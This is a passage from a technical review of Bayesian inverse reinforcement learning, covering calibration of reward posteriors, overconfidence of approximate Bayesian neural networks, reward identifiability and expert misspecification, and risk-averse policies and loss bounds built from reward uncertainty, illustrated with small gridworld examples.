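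Checking the interval for each reward separately also doesn't test whether a method captures the correlations between rewards. Suppose ten squares have perfectly correlated unknown rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1. A method that treats the rewards as independent can have correctly calibrated intervals for every square, but its 90% interval for their sum would contain the truth only 40% of the time. A planner adds up rewards along a route, so this error would affect its decisions. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports a related problem with a softmax model of choice. Across 999 simulations, the intervals for single parameters were calibrated, but this check did not detect that the data only weakly identified some parameters in combination.

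Someone with five real demonstrations also needs to know whether the method works on those five, not just on average over simulated sets. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a calibration check conditional on the observed data. It still tests only the computation, not the model's assumptions.

The time needed for repeated fitting helps explain why the evidence comes from small grids. Training QVIRL once on Space Invaders took about 7 hours on a graphics processor, so 100 runs would take about 29 days. A calibration test would also need a newly trained expert for each sampled reward function. For grids with one reward per square, Bajgar and colleagues describe a version of QVIRL that stores the means and covariances of the state values directly. If they used that version to get the 90.1% figure, the figure does not show how well a neural network's uncertainty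 extends to states outside its training data.

### Too much confidence between the data

Approximate posteriors over network weights have known faults of their own, and a small reward network shows where one of them comes from. Let x be a robot's position along a corridor and let

$$r(x) = b - c_1 \max(x, 0) - c_2 \max(-x, 0).$$

Suppose the evidence fixes the reward at 0 for x = −1 and x = 1 but doesn't determine it in between. Then $c_1$ and $c_2$ must both equal b, which is the reward at x = 0. Because the three weights rise and fall together, the reward under the exact posterior is uncertain in the middle but not at the ends.

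A mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so the variance is Var(b) + Var($c_1$) at x = 1 but only Var(b) at x = 0. If the approximation is confident at the ends, it must be at least as confident in the middle, where there is no evidence.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a general version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their mean-field result concerns two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the mean-field variance cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both inputs, it is at most 0.14 at such a point. With dropout on the hidden units, the limit is the larger of the two variances, so the standard deviation is at most 0.1.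 The dropout limit applies between any two inputs, even if the line joining them does not pass through the origin.

These limits depend only on the form of the approximation, so better training or a different prior cannot remove them. They apply equally to reward networks. They matter less when the demonstrations leave the rewards at both ends uncertain. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 at each end, the mean-field bound allows a standard deviation of up to 1.41 in between.

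Foong and colleagues also trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network both gave much wider uncertainty between the clusters than near them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave no more uncertainty between the clusters than near them. The exact posterior therefore doesn't seem to share their overconfidence between the clusters.

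Deeper networks can avoid it in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers both approximations can represent almost any pattern of means and variances, but in their experiments training often failed to find a good one. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports more encouraging results. A mean-field network with three hidden layers showed considerable uncertainty in the gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while one with a single hidden layer showed little.

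### Cold posteriors and unfamiliar inputs

Sharpening a posterior, as in the "cold posterior" effect described earlier, means raising its density to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1. For a normal posterior, this multiplies the standard deviation by √T. At T = 0.25 the intervals are half as wide, so 90% intervals that had the correct coverage before sharpening now contain the truth only 59% of the time.

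Researchers disagree about why sharpening helps predictions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found little evidence of the effect with accurate sampling and attributed most of it to data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). *CLEAR* (2025), a method for calibrating regression models, instead points to poor priors. It cites studies in which some approximations gave better estimates than exact inference because the prior treated all weights as independent and normal, which would make the exact posterior a poor target.

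*CLEAR* recommends multiplying a trained network's epistemic uncertainty and its noise estimate by separate correction factors. In regression, these factors can be determined from observed outcomes, but this is harder in inverse reinforcement learning because the rewards are not observed. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) extends simulation-based checks to produce roughly calibrated intervals. This could suit rewards better because the true rewards are known in a simulation, though the corrected intervals would still depend on how the simulator models the expert's behavior.

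Inputs unlike those in the demonstrations cause further problems. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that mean-field inference did well on standard regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically on inputs that lay in a gap in the training data. Exact inference can instead make the predicted reward very noisy. If every demonstrated floor is dry, the network's input for water is always 0, and the weight on that input keeps its prior. When the robot meets a puddle, each sampled network adds a different random number to the reward. This doubt is justified, but with 100 such inputs of size 1 and N(0, 1) weights, the added noise has a standard deviation of 10 and may outweigh everything the network has learned. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that accurately sampled networks coped surprisingly badly with changed inputs.

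### A benchmark with known posteriors

These faults persist. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) still describes estimating a posterior over network weights as challenging because there are so many weights. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent assessment in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial targets from known priors, including a Bayesian neural network. They then compared 17 methods against the resulting reference posterior for each task.

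Their main target is the error that one should expect from a prediction $\hat r$, given the reference posterior. For squared error, the part due to lack of knowledge is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \hat r)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \hat r\big)^2,$$

where r is the unknown true value. Suppose the reference posterior has mean 2 and variance 1, while a network predicts 0 and also states a variance of 1. The stated variance matches the reference perfectly, but the expected squared error is 5. Most of the 17 methods tracked the variance more closely than the expected error, so they missed their own bias. AVRIL's means, which stayed too close to the prior, are an example of this kind of bias in reward inference.

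The two methods that Wizgall and colleagues found closest to the reference both use Gaussian processes. The benchmark covers regression, where the training data contain noisy values of the unknown function. Demonstrations provide only indirect evidence about rewards, so the ranking may not hold for inverse reinforcement learning.

### A network that flagged unfamiliar conditions

The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network has also been a useful warning of poor performance on a physical robot. In *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019) used Bayes by Backprop to learn a controller from demonstrations. One test was to swing up and balance a motorised pendulum with different weights attached to its pole. The network had to infer the change in weight from a short history of states, actions and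 rewards. After training with one weight, it was more uncertain in the conditions where it went on to earn less reward.

In simulated locomotion tasks, the controller requested new demonstrations when its smoothed uncertainty exceeded a multiple of its average in the conditions it had already trained on. When the conditions came in random order, it performed nearly as well as a learner that requested demonstrations every time, and it made fewer requests.

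This network modelled a policy rather than a reward; Thakur's thesis, *Uncertainty Aware Behavioral Cloning using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), describes the approach as behavioural cloning. A heavier pole changes which torque is right, but the goal is still to balance it upright. A policy network's uncertainty should therefore rise when the weight changes, but a reward network's might not need to.

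The experiments also did not test calibration. The controller compares its uncertainty with its own past average, so it would request the same demonstrations even if every standard deviation were ten times too small. Higher uncertainty in worse conditions is enough for a warning system, but not for a 90% interval, which should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

### No published test of reward-network weights

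No one appears to have published a calibration test for a posterior over the weights of a reward network. Neither the limit-order-book study nor the Bayesian REX work included one.

Such a test would take little compute on small grids. An experimenter could draw network weights from the prior, compute the rewards, simulate five demonstrations and fit the approximate posterior, then repeat this a few hundred times. They would need to report coverage separately for visited squares, unvisited squares and squares between two demonstrated regions, because an overall average could hide the faults that Foong and colleagues found. Comparing likelihoods would show whether the posterior had barely moved from the prior, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same small network could serve as the reference.

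The rewards should not all come from the network's own prior, which may imply an expert who almost never errs. A second set of grids, with a few goals and hazards and no reward elsewhere, would show whether the intervals still contain the true reward as often as stated when the rewards are ones a person could plausibly have.

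## Which errors does the posterior fail to show?

A posterior shows how much uncertainty comes from having a small sample of demonstrations. More demonstrations reduce this sampling error, but several reward functions may still predict exactly the same behaviour, and the expert may still not behave as the model assumes. The calibration tests on simulated grids cannot reveal a wrong model of the expert.

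### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited demonstrations would single out one reward function. Usually they would not. Let Φ assign any number to each state, with 0 where the task ends. Reward shaping changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the bonus for entering a state cancels the charge for leaving it one step later, so only the starting state matters:

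$$\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), which leaves the Boltzmann expert's action probabilities unchanged.

If Φ(B) = 2 for the wet square and Φ = 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, then entering B earns −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 and moving from B to the charger earns 1 − 2 = −1. The direct route is still worth 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the dry detour, which avoids B, is still worth 0.729. The new reward function rewards stepping into the water, which the original penalises, yet no demonstration on this floor can distinguish the two.

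*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when the reward depends on the state and action, a policy leaves one number per state undetermined. The proof uses an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, but the same count applies here. The reward has 12 numbers, one for each possible move. The expert's action probabilities supply only 7 independent numbers, because they must add up to 1 in each of the five squares where the robot acts. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) draws on an earlier proof by Skalse and other colleagues that also covers the Boltzmann expert. In that proof, besides shaping, only one other change to the reward leaves the policy the same, which is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

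The ambiguity is greater if the expert always acts optimally, because the observer then learns only which actions are best. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but meeting this criterion is not evidence that the reward is the true one.

Restricting the reward network can remove some of the freedom. If its only input is the square the robot enters, it cannot represent the shaped reward above, which subtracts 2 whenever the robot leaves B, whatever the destination. Two numbers still remain free on this floor, the potential's value on A and E and its value on B, D and F. Because the squares alternate like those of a chessboard, such a potential still gives a reward that depends only on the square entered.

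### What the prior decides

Since r and r′ have the same likelihood, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(r' \mid D)}{p(r \mid D)} = \frac{p(r')}{p(r)}$$

for any set of demonstrations D. Suppose each of the 12 moves has an independent N(0, 1) prior on its reward, and unlimited demonstrations have settled everything except Φ(B). The posterior for Φ(B) is then normal with mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.47. The reward for going right from A has mean −0.45 and standard deviation 0.42, while its true value is −1. The prior prefers small numbers, so it spreads the penalty between entering the water and leaving it.

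The posterior shows this ambiguity because its standard deviation stops shrinking at 0.42, but the prior alone sets both that value and the mean. A user who sees the standard deviation cannot tell whether more demonstrations would reduce it. KD-BIRL's concentration theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not help.

Not knowing which of the equivalent rewards is correct does no harm if the apprentice works in the same environment as the demonstrations, with the same discount factor, because these rewards then rank all policies identically. Changing the starting positions does no harm either. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the standard expert models cannot guarantee the same when the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

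Suppose the dynamics change because someone puts a barrier around the wet square, so that a move towards B leaves the robot where it is. A reward table with one entry per square and move still gives 0.8 for going right from A. The apprentice can collect this at every step, for a discounted total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, so it pushes against the barrier forever instead of taking the detour. A reward that also depends on the next square would avoid this failure, because the robot would have to enter B to get the bonus.

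That extra input creates another ambiguity when outcomes are random. In an example based on one by Skalse and Abate, the floor is slippery, and the action "right" moves the robot straight right or along either rightward diagonal with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to each of these outcomes. Another assigns −1 to moving straight right and 2 to each diagonal. Both average 1, so the expert behaves identically under them. On a dry floor, where "right" always moves the robot straight right, the first function still gives 1 but the second gives −1.

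A new task may also require a longer or shorter horizon. With Φ(B) = 10 and γ = 0.9, the routes have the same values as before. If the apprentice plans with γ = 0.8, the penalty for leaving B no longer cancels the bonus for entering it. The direct route is then worth 0.8 and the detour only 0.512, so the apprentice takes the direct route through the water.

### Choosing an average reward

If several rewards fit the demonstrations and the environment is about to change, the apprentice needs a rule for deciding which reward to plan with. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of rewards that fit. For a fixed weighting of these rewards, the policy that is best for the average reward also has the lowest average loss across them.

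Lazzati and Metelli prove that the uniform prior suggested by Ramachandran and Amir can favour some policies before any data arrive. For example, suppose option X ends the task with an unknown reward, while option Y leads to a second choice between two unknown rewards. If all three rewards are independent and uniform and there is no discounting, Y is best with probability 2/3. The two policies that choose Y each have prior probability 1/3, and the two that choose X each have 1/6.

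They instead use a uniform distribution over a set of rewards with bounded values and bounded advantages (an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the best Q-value in that state). The set gives every relevant policy the same prior weight, and its centroid has a simple formula. For a Boltzmann expert who can reach every state, it is, up to rescaling,

$$\bar r(s,a) = \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)},$$

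where π is the expert's policy. The most probable action in each state earns 0 and the others earn less. On the six squares with β = 2, going right from A earns −1.66, so the apprentice ignores the barrier and takes the detour.

But the centroid also penalises actions that the expert avoided only because of where they led. Moving left from F, away from the charger, earns −0.38, although its true reward is 0. If someone swaps the robot's controls at F, "left" becomes the move that reaches the charger. The apprentice can avoid the penalty on "left" by pressing "down", which now leads back to E, and moving between E and F forever. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on 10 × 10 grids with reversed controls, the apprentice likewise tended to repeat the expert's actions. The simulations compare behaviours and do not measure loss under a true reward. Weighting policies equally is also a prior belief,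 and it may not hold in the new environment.

Estimating the centroid takes far more trajectories when the expert is noisy than when it is deterministic. With six states, four actions, 90% confidence and an expert who visits every state in at least half of its trajectories, nine trajectories are enough if the expert is deterministic. For a Boltzmann expert who takes every action at least 10% of the time, the corresponding bound for an error of 0.5 is about 150,000 trajectories. This bound is surely conservative, but it provides no guarantee for five trajectories.

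### When the expert is noisier than the model assumes

Return to the choice between a tiled room (A) and a carpeted room (B). The true reward gap is 2 and the true β is 1, so the expert picks A 88% of the time. The model assumes β = 2, so it looks for the gap d that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}} = 0.88,$$

and the estimate tends to 1. Without a prior, its standard error after n choices is approximately

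$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\beta^2\,p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.42\,n}},$$

where β = 2 is the assumed value and p = 0.88. With five choices this gives 0.69, so the truth lies about 1.5 standard errors from the value to which the estimate tends. With 100 choices the standard error is 0.15, and the truth lies about 6.5 standard errors away. (The formula is rough for five choices. The expert picks A all five times with probability 53%, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is then infinite.)

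A prior hardly helps after many observed choices. With the N(0, 2) prior on the gap and 88 choices of A out of 100, the 90% credible interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.24. More data narrow the posterior around the wrong value. With few demonstrations, the interval may be wide enough to include the truth, which hides the faulty assumption.

This error may be harmless, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that, given unlimited data, a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact. But the scale matters when the apprentice weighs the inferred reward against a penalty in known units. If cleaning the tiled room uses 1.5 units more energy, it is worthwhile under the true reward gap of 2 but not under the inferred gap of 1.

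### A short-sighted expert

Other wrong assumptions about the expert can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a person can plug the robot into a weak socket on the first move for a reward of 1, or take it to a charger for a reward of 4 on the fourth move. The person is short-sighted and discounts with γ = 0.5, so the charger is worth 0.5³ × 4 = 0.5 at the start. With β = 1, the person picks the socket 62% of the time.

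The model knows β and the socket's reward but assumes γ = 0.9. The charger's reward R must then satisfy 0.9³ × R = 0.5 to explain the same choices, so R = 0.69. If the socket and the charger were side by side, the person would prefer the charger (a reward of 4 versus 1), but the apprentice would pick the socket (1 versus 0.69). Further demonstrations of the original choice narrow the posterior around 0.69.

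If the observer wants only the optimal policy, the Boltzmann model can recover it even when the expert isn't Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate show that the expert may follow any rule that gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest. The short-sighted person breaks the second condition at the start, because a patient planner would choose the charger. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification.

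Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the error can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5 when rewards are unrestricted.

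These are worst cases that rely on extreme rewards. On the six squares, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 reverses the preference between the two routes only if Φ(B) exceeds about 82, which is practically impossible under an N(0, 1) prior on rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction does not exclude the true reward. The socket example shows that a large error in the discount factor can matter even without such extreme rewards.

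### Can the observer learn how the expert plans?

Demonstrations alone cannot determine the expert's reward function, even if we infer the expert's way of planning along with it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. They show that any reward function can explain any policy, given some planner. Someone who takes the dry detour may be a good planner who dislikes water, or may love water and always choose the worst option by their own reward function.

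A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. The planner that always chooses the worst action is about as simple as the one that always chooses the best, so reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair of similar complexity. Other pairs are simpler still, such as a zero reward with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, partly informally, that such degenerate pairs are simpler than any realistic account of human biases.

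They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be learned from observation. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the perfectly bad planner. The theorem is therefore no reason to abandon the Boltzmann model, but it does mean that a posterior depends on assumptions about the expert that behaviour alone cannot establish.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid a detailed planner model. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how much reward the demonstrator loses. The method keeps every reward function r for which

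$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k,$$

where J is the expected discounted sum of rewards, on a fixed scale, and $\pi_k$ is the demonstrator's policy. The intersection of these sets over all demonstrators is the feasible reward set. It can only shrink as demonstrators join, and it may identify optimal behaviour even if nobody demonstrated it.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best achievable under the inferred reward, and with 20 demonstrators the shortfall was 0.043. A maximum-entropy baseline barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who each ignored all but one portal. The baseline used β = 1 for every demonstrator, so the comparison does not cover methods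 that estimate each demonstrator's skill.

The method needed 100 trajectories of up to 40 steps from each demonstrator, or 2,000 in total. If the limit $\varepsilon_k$ is too small, the feasible set excludes the true reward, and noise in the visit counts from five trajectories could have the same effect. A constant reward always satisfies the constraints, so Kim and colleagues add a rule to select the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy. The feasible set does not assign probabilities to the rewards inside it.

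### What the remedies cost in data

Putting a prior on β needs no extra demonstrations and makes the error visible in the posterior. Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 2 in the tiles example, and the gap has its N(0, 2) prior. Because the likelihood depends only on β × d, even after unlimited choices the posterior puts 49% on the true pair (β = 1, gap 2) and 51% on a false pair (β = 2, gap 1). Telling them apart requires choices with a known reward gap. If that gap is 2, estimating β = 1 with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 38 such choices, far more than the five demonstrations the observer may have.

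With a wider model of the expert, varying the demonstrations helps more than adding to their number. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with biases such as short planning horizons. In the socket example, such a model would include both a patient person who values the charger at 0.69 and a short-sighted one who values it at 4. Repeats of the original choice can never distinguish them. With the socket and charger side by side, the first picks the charger 42% of the time and the second 95%, so three choices of the charger would favour the second explanation by more than 11 to 1. But the observer must have thought of short-sightedness to know which situation to set up.

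A second environment can resolve the shaping ambiguity in the same way. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two experts who share a reward but face different dynamics. The environments must differ in the right places. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if some shaped version of the reward is the same in both. For example, blocking the way from F to E would reveal nothing about Φ(B). With the barrier around B, a single move up from A favours the true reward over the one with Φ(B) = 2 by about 20 to 1.

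Evidence from a second discount factor requires more demonstrations. Changing γ from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the gap between the two routes by only 0.1 for each unit of Φ(B). Even if everything else were known, the observer would need about 160 choices at A from an expert with β = 2 and the second discount factor to estimate Φ(B) with a standard error of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if the experts are irrational in unknown ways, even an unlimited number of environments may not be enough.

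Comparisons can supply evidence that demonstrations lack, and Skalse and Abate recommend combining data sources. But ranking complete routes from A to the charger does not reveal shaping if the ranker discounts as the model assumes, because shaping changes all the routes' totals equally. Comparing single moves does reveal it, provided the owner judges only the step itself. Suppose the owner is asked whether stepping from A onto the dry square D is better than stepping onto B. With β = 2, the owner prefers D with probability 88% under the true reward and 17% under the shaped one, so an answer of D favours the true reward by about 5 to 1. An owner who also thinks about where each step leads is comparing Q-values, and the difference between the two moves' Q-values is the same under both rewards.

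## What can be decided with an uncertain reward?

An apprentice that maximises its average return needs only the posterior mean reward. The posterior's spread matters for other decisions, such as whether to avoid a risk, whether a policy is good enough to use, and which demonstration to request next.

### Avoiding squares that might be bad

A cautious apprentice can maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the mean return. Here, CVaR is the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions drawn from the posterior. If the return is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, CVaR equals m − 1.755s.

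Suppose the reward for entering the wet square B has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and everything else on the six squares is known. The direct route has a mean return of 0.9, against 0.729 for the detour, so an apprentice that maximises the mean goes through B. The direct route's CVaR is 0.37, so a cautious apprentice takes the detour. But if the method understated the standard deviation as 0.09, the CVaR would be 0.74 and the cautious apprentice would also go through B, with no visible sign that the posterior was too narrow.

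Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, showed how to find such a policy from N posterior draws $r_1, \dots, r_N$. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Its return under $r_i$ is then $u \cdot r_i$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{u,\,\sigma}\ \sigma - \frac{10}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\ \sigma - u\cdot r_i\big),$$

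where u must be non-negative and consistent with the transition probabilities. For a fixed policy, the best σ is the 10th percentile of its returns. With 20 draws, for example, the expression equals the mean of the two lowest. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Maximising the 10th percentile itself, known as the value at risk, is NP-hard, and that measure also ignores how bad the cases below it are.

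Pure caution can produce useless behaviour, such as a car that never merges onto a busy road, so Brown and colleagues also let the user trade CVaR against the mean. Another option is to measure each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference is $w\cdot(\mu_\pi - \mu_E)$, where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ are the feature totals of the apprentice and the expert. An uncertain weight has no effect on the difference when the two totals for its feature match. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the result as imitating the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and improving on the demonstrator where it is not. Taking the difference also cancels the shaping terms that demonstrations cannot determine, whereas the worst 10% of raw returns can depend on them.

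### Cautious policies on the 100 grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared both aims on the 8 × 8 grids from their calibration test. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100 under the true reward. The last two columns evaluate each policy under ValueWalk's posterior, the most accurate available.

| Policy | True reward | Posterior mean | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
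| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

The cautious objective raised the worst-case return by only 2.2 points for ValueWalk and 0.7 for QVIRL, less than the standard errors of the individual results. It lowered QVIRL's posterior mean return by 17 points and ValueWalk's by 4. ValueWalk's ordinary policy also had a higher worst-case return than QVIRL's cautious one, so a more accurate posterior helped more than a cautious objective.

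The accompanying text says that caution lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's cautious policy did better on every measure. This doesn't show that AVRIL's uncertainty is accurate, because its mean reward was so misleading that avoiding the squares with the widest distributions may have been enough to prevent the worst mistakes.

The truly optimal policy looks poor under the posterior because it crosses squares missing from the demonstrations when their true rewards are good. An observer with five short demonstrations cannot know that these rewards are good. The posterior for these squares stays close to the prior, which gives each one a 63% chance of a negative reward.

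The posterior also overestimates the reward the apprentice will earn. ValueWalk's ordinary policy averages 112.1 under the posterior but earns 75.4. With an exact posterior, the two figures should agree on average before they are rescaled by each grid's true reward, so the rescaling may explain some of the gap. The terminal squares may explain more. The best tenth of the squares are terminal, so the robot cannot stay on them and collect their rewards repeatedly, but the prior allows equally high rewards on squares where it can.

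### Bounding how much a policy could lose

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) bound the expected value difference of any given policy, here called its loss. They draw N reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's loss under each one, and sort the losses so that $Y_1 \le \dots \le Y_N$. Scaling a reward also scales the loss, so they require the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1.

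Let ν be the 95th percentile of the loss under the posterior. Each independent draw falls below ν with probability 0.95, and $Y_k$ is at least ν if no more than k − 1 draws fall below it. Therefore

$$P(\nu \le Y_k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i}\, 0.95^{\,i}\; 0.05^{\,N-i}.$$

The bound is $Y_k$ for the smallest $k$ that makes this probability at least 95%. With 1,000 draws, that is the 962nd smallest loss instead of the 950th. The adjustment accounts only for the error from using a limited number of draws, not for errors in the posterior itself.

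After one demonstrated detour on the six squares, the posterior probability that the expert minds the wet floor is 77%. The detour loses nothing if the expert minds and 0.171 if not, so the 95th percentile of its loss is 0.171. After three identical demonstrations, the probability is above 97%, so the 95th percentile of the loss falls to 0.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain. They compared it with an older guarantee by Syed and Schapire which, like Abbeel and Ng's bound, applies Hoeffding's inequality to feature totals.

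| Demonstrations | Posterior bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |
| 23,146 | – | 0.94 |

The posterior bound was at least as large as the true loss on 98% of the grids. The older method needs 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the bound that the posterior method gives after one. No policy can lose more than 10 on these grids, so the older bound is uninformative with fewer than about 200 demonstrations.

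However, the older bound holds for any reward that is linear in the features, and it requires neither a prior nor a Boltzmann expert. The posterior bound needs fewer demonstrations because it assumes both, and in this test the assumptions were close to true. When Brown and Niekum simulated an expert who acted at random 20% of the time, the bound remained accurate for an assumed β between about 1 and 10. With β = 50, it often fell below the true loss because the method treated the expert's mistakes as deliberate.

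Ranking policies is less demanding than bounding their losses. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the method one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps and three policies to assess. The posterior bounds on loss were 0.85 for a safe driver who preferred the right lane, 1.09 for one who ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one who tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature totals ranked the safe driver last, because the demonstrator had used all the lanes and the bound gave more weight to this difference in lane use than to rare collisions. Halving every posterior bound would leave the ranking unchanged, but the bounds could no longer serve as safety limits.

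A posterior that is too narrow can make the bound falsely reassuring and, in the extreme case, meaningless. If the posterior shrinks to a single reward function and the apprentice follows the optimal policy for that function, the calculated loss is zero whatever the true reward is.

### When are there enough demonstrations?

A robot with such a bound on its policy's loss can stop asking for demonstrations once the bound falls below a tolerance. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops this rule and divides the loss by the gap in expected return between the optimal policy and a random one, so a tolerance of 0.3 means giving up at most 30% of the possible improvement over random behaviour.

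The study compared the posterior rule with two simpler ones on grids, a driving task, Lunar Lander and a task with a lava pit. One stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces them. In the two tasks with discrete states, the posterior rule was almost perfectly accurate in determining whether the policy was good enough, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Waiting for an unchanged policy took slightly fewer demonstrations in those two tasks but was much less accurate, because several similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. Across all the tasks, the posterior rule needed fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule but was not significantly more accurate.

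Eleven people also taught the system on the grid and driving tasks by choosing actions in individual states. With a tolerance of 0.3, the posterior rule stopped after they had covered 22% of the states on the grid and 25% in the driving task. The simpler rules required between 45% and 69%. The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher on average, but the difference was not significant. They needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, who picked states at random, possibly because people chose more informative examples.

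This stopping rule depends heavily on the width of the posterior. It checks its bound after every demonstration and stops the first time the bound is low enough. An exact posterior allows repeated checks because its probabilities already account for all the data so far, but with an overconfident posterior, each check is another chance to stop too early. In simulations with deliberately bad demonstrations, false declarations of success stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

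### Asking where the possible loss is largest

If the robot needs more demonstrations, it can also choose where they should start. In ActiveVaR, which Brown and colleagues proposed alongside the vase example, the robot calculates the 95th percentile of the loss for each starting state. It then asks the expert what to do in the state where this percentile is highest, updates the posterior and repeats.

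For the vase, the robot generated 50 random table layouts and asked about the one where its placement might be furthest from the intended one. In simulations with known preferences, this gave smaller placement errors than random questions. On grids with a barrier and only a few informative states, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as chosen ones to reach a very low worst-case loss. The saving is often smaller, and in tests of the stopping rule on discrete tasks, choosing questions this way reduced the share of states needed by about 13%.

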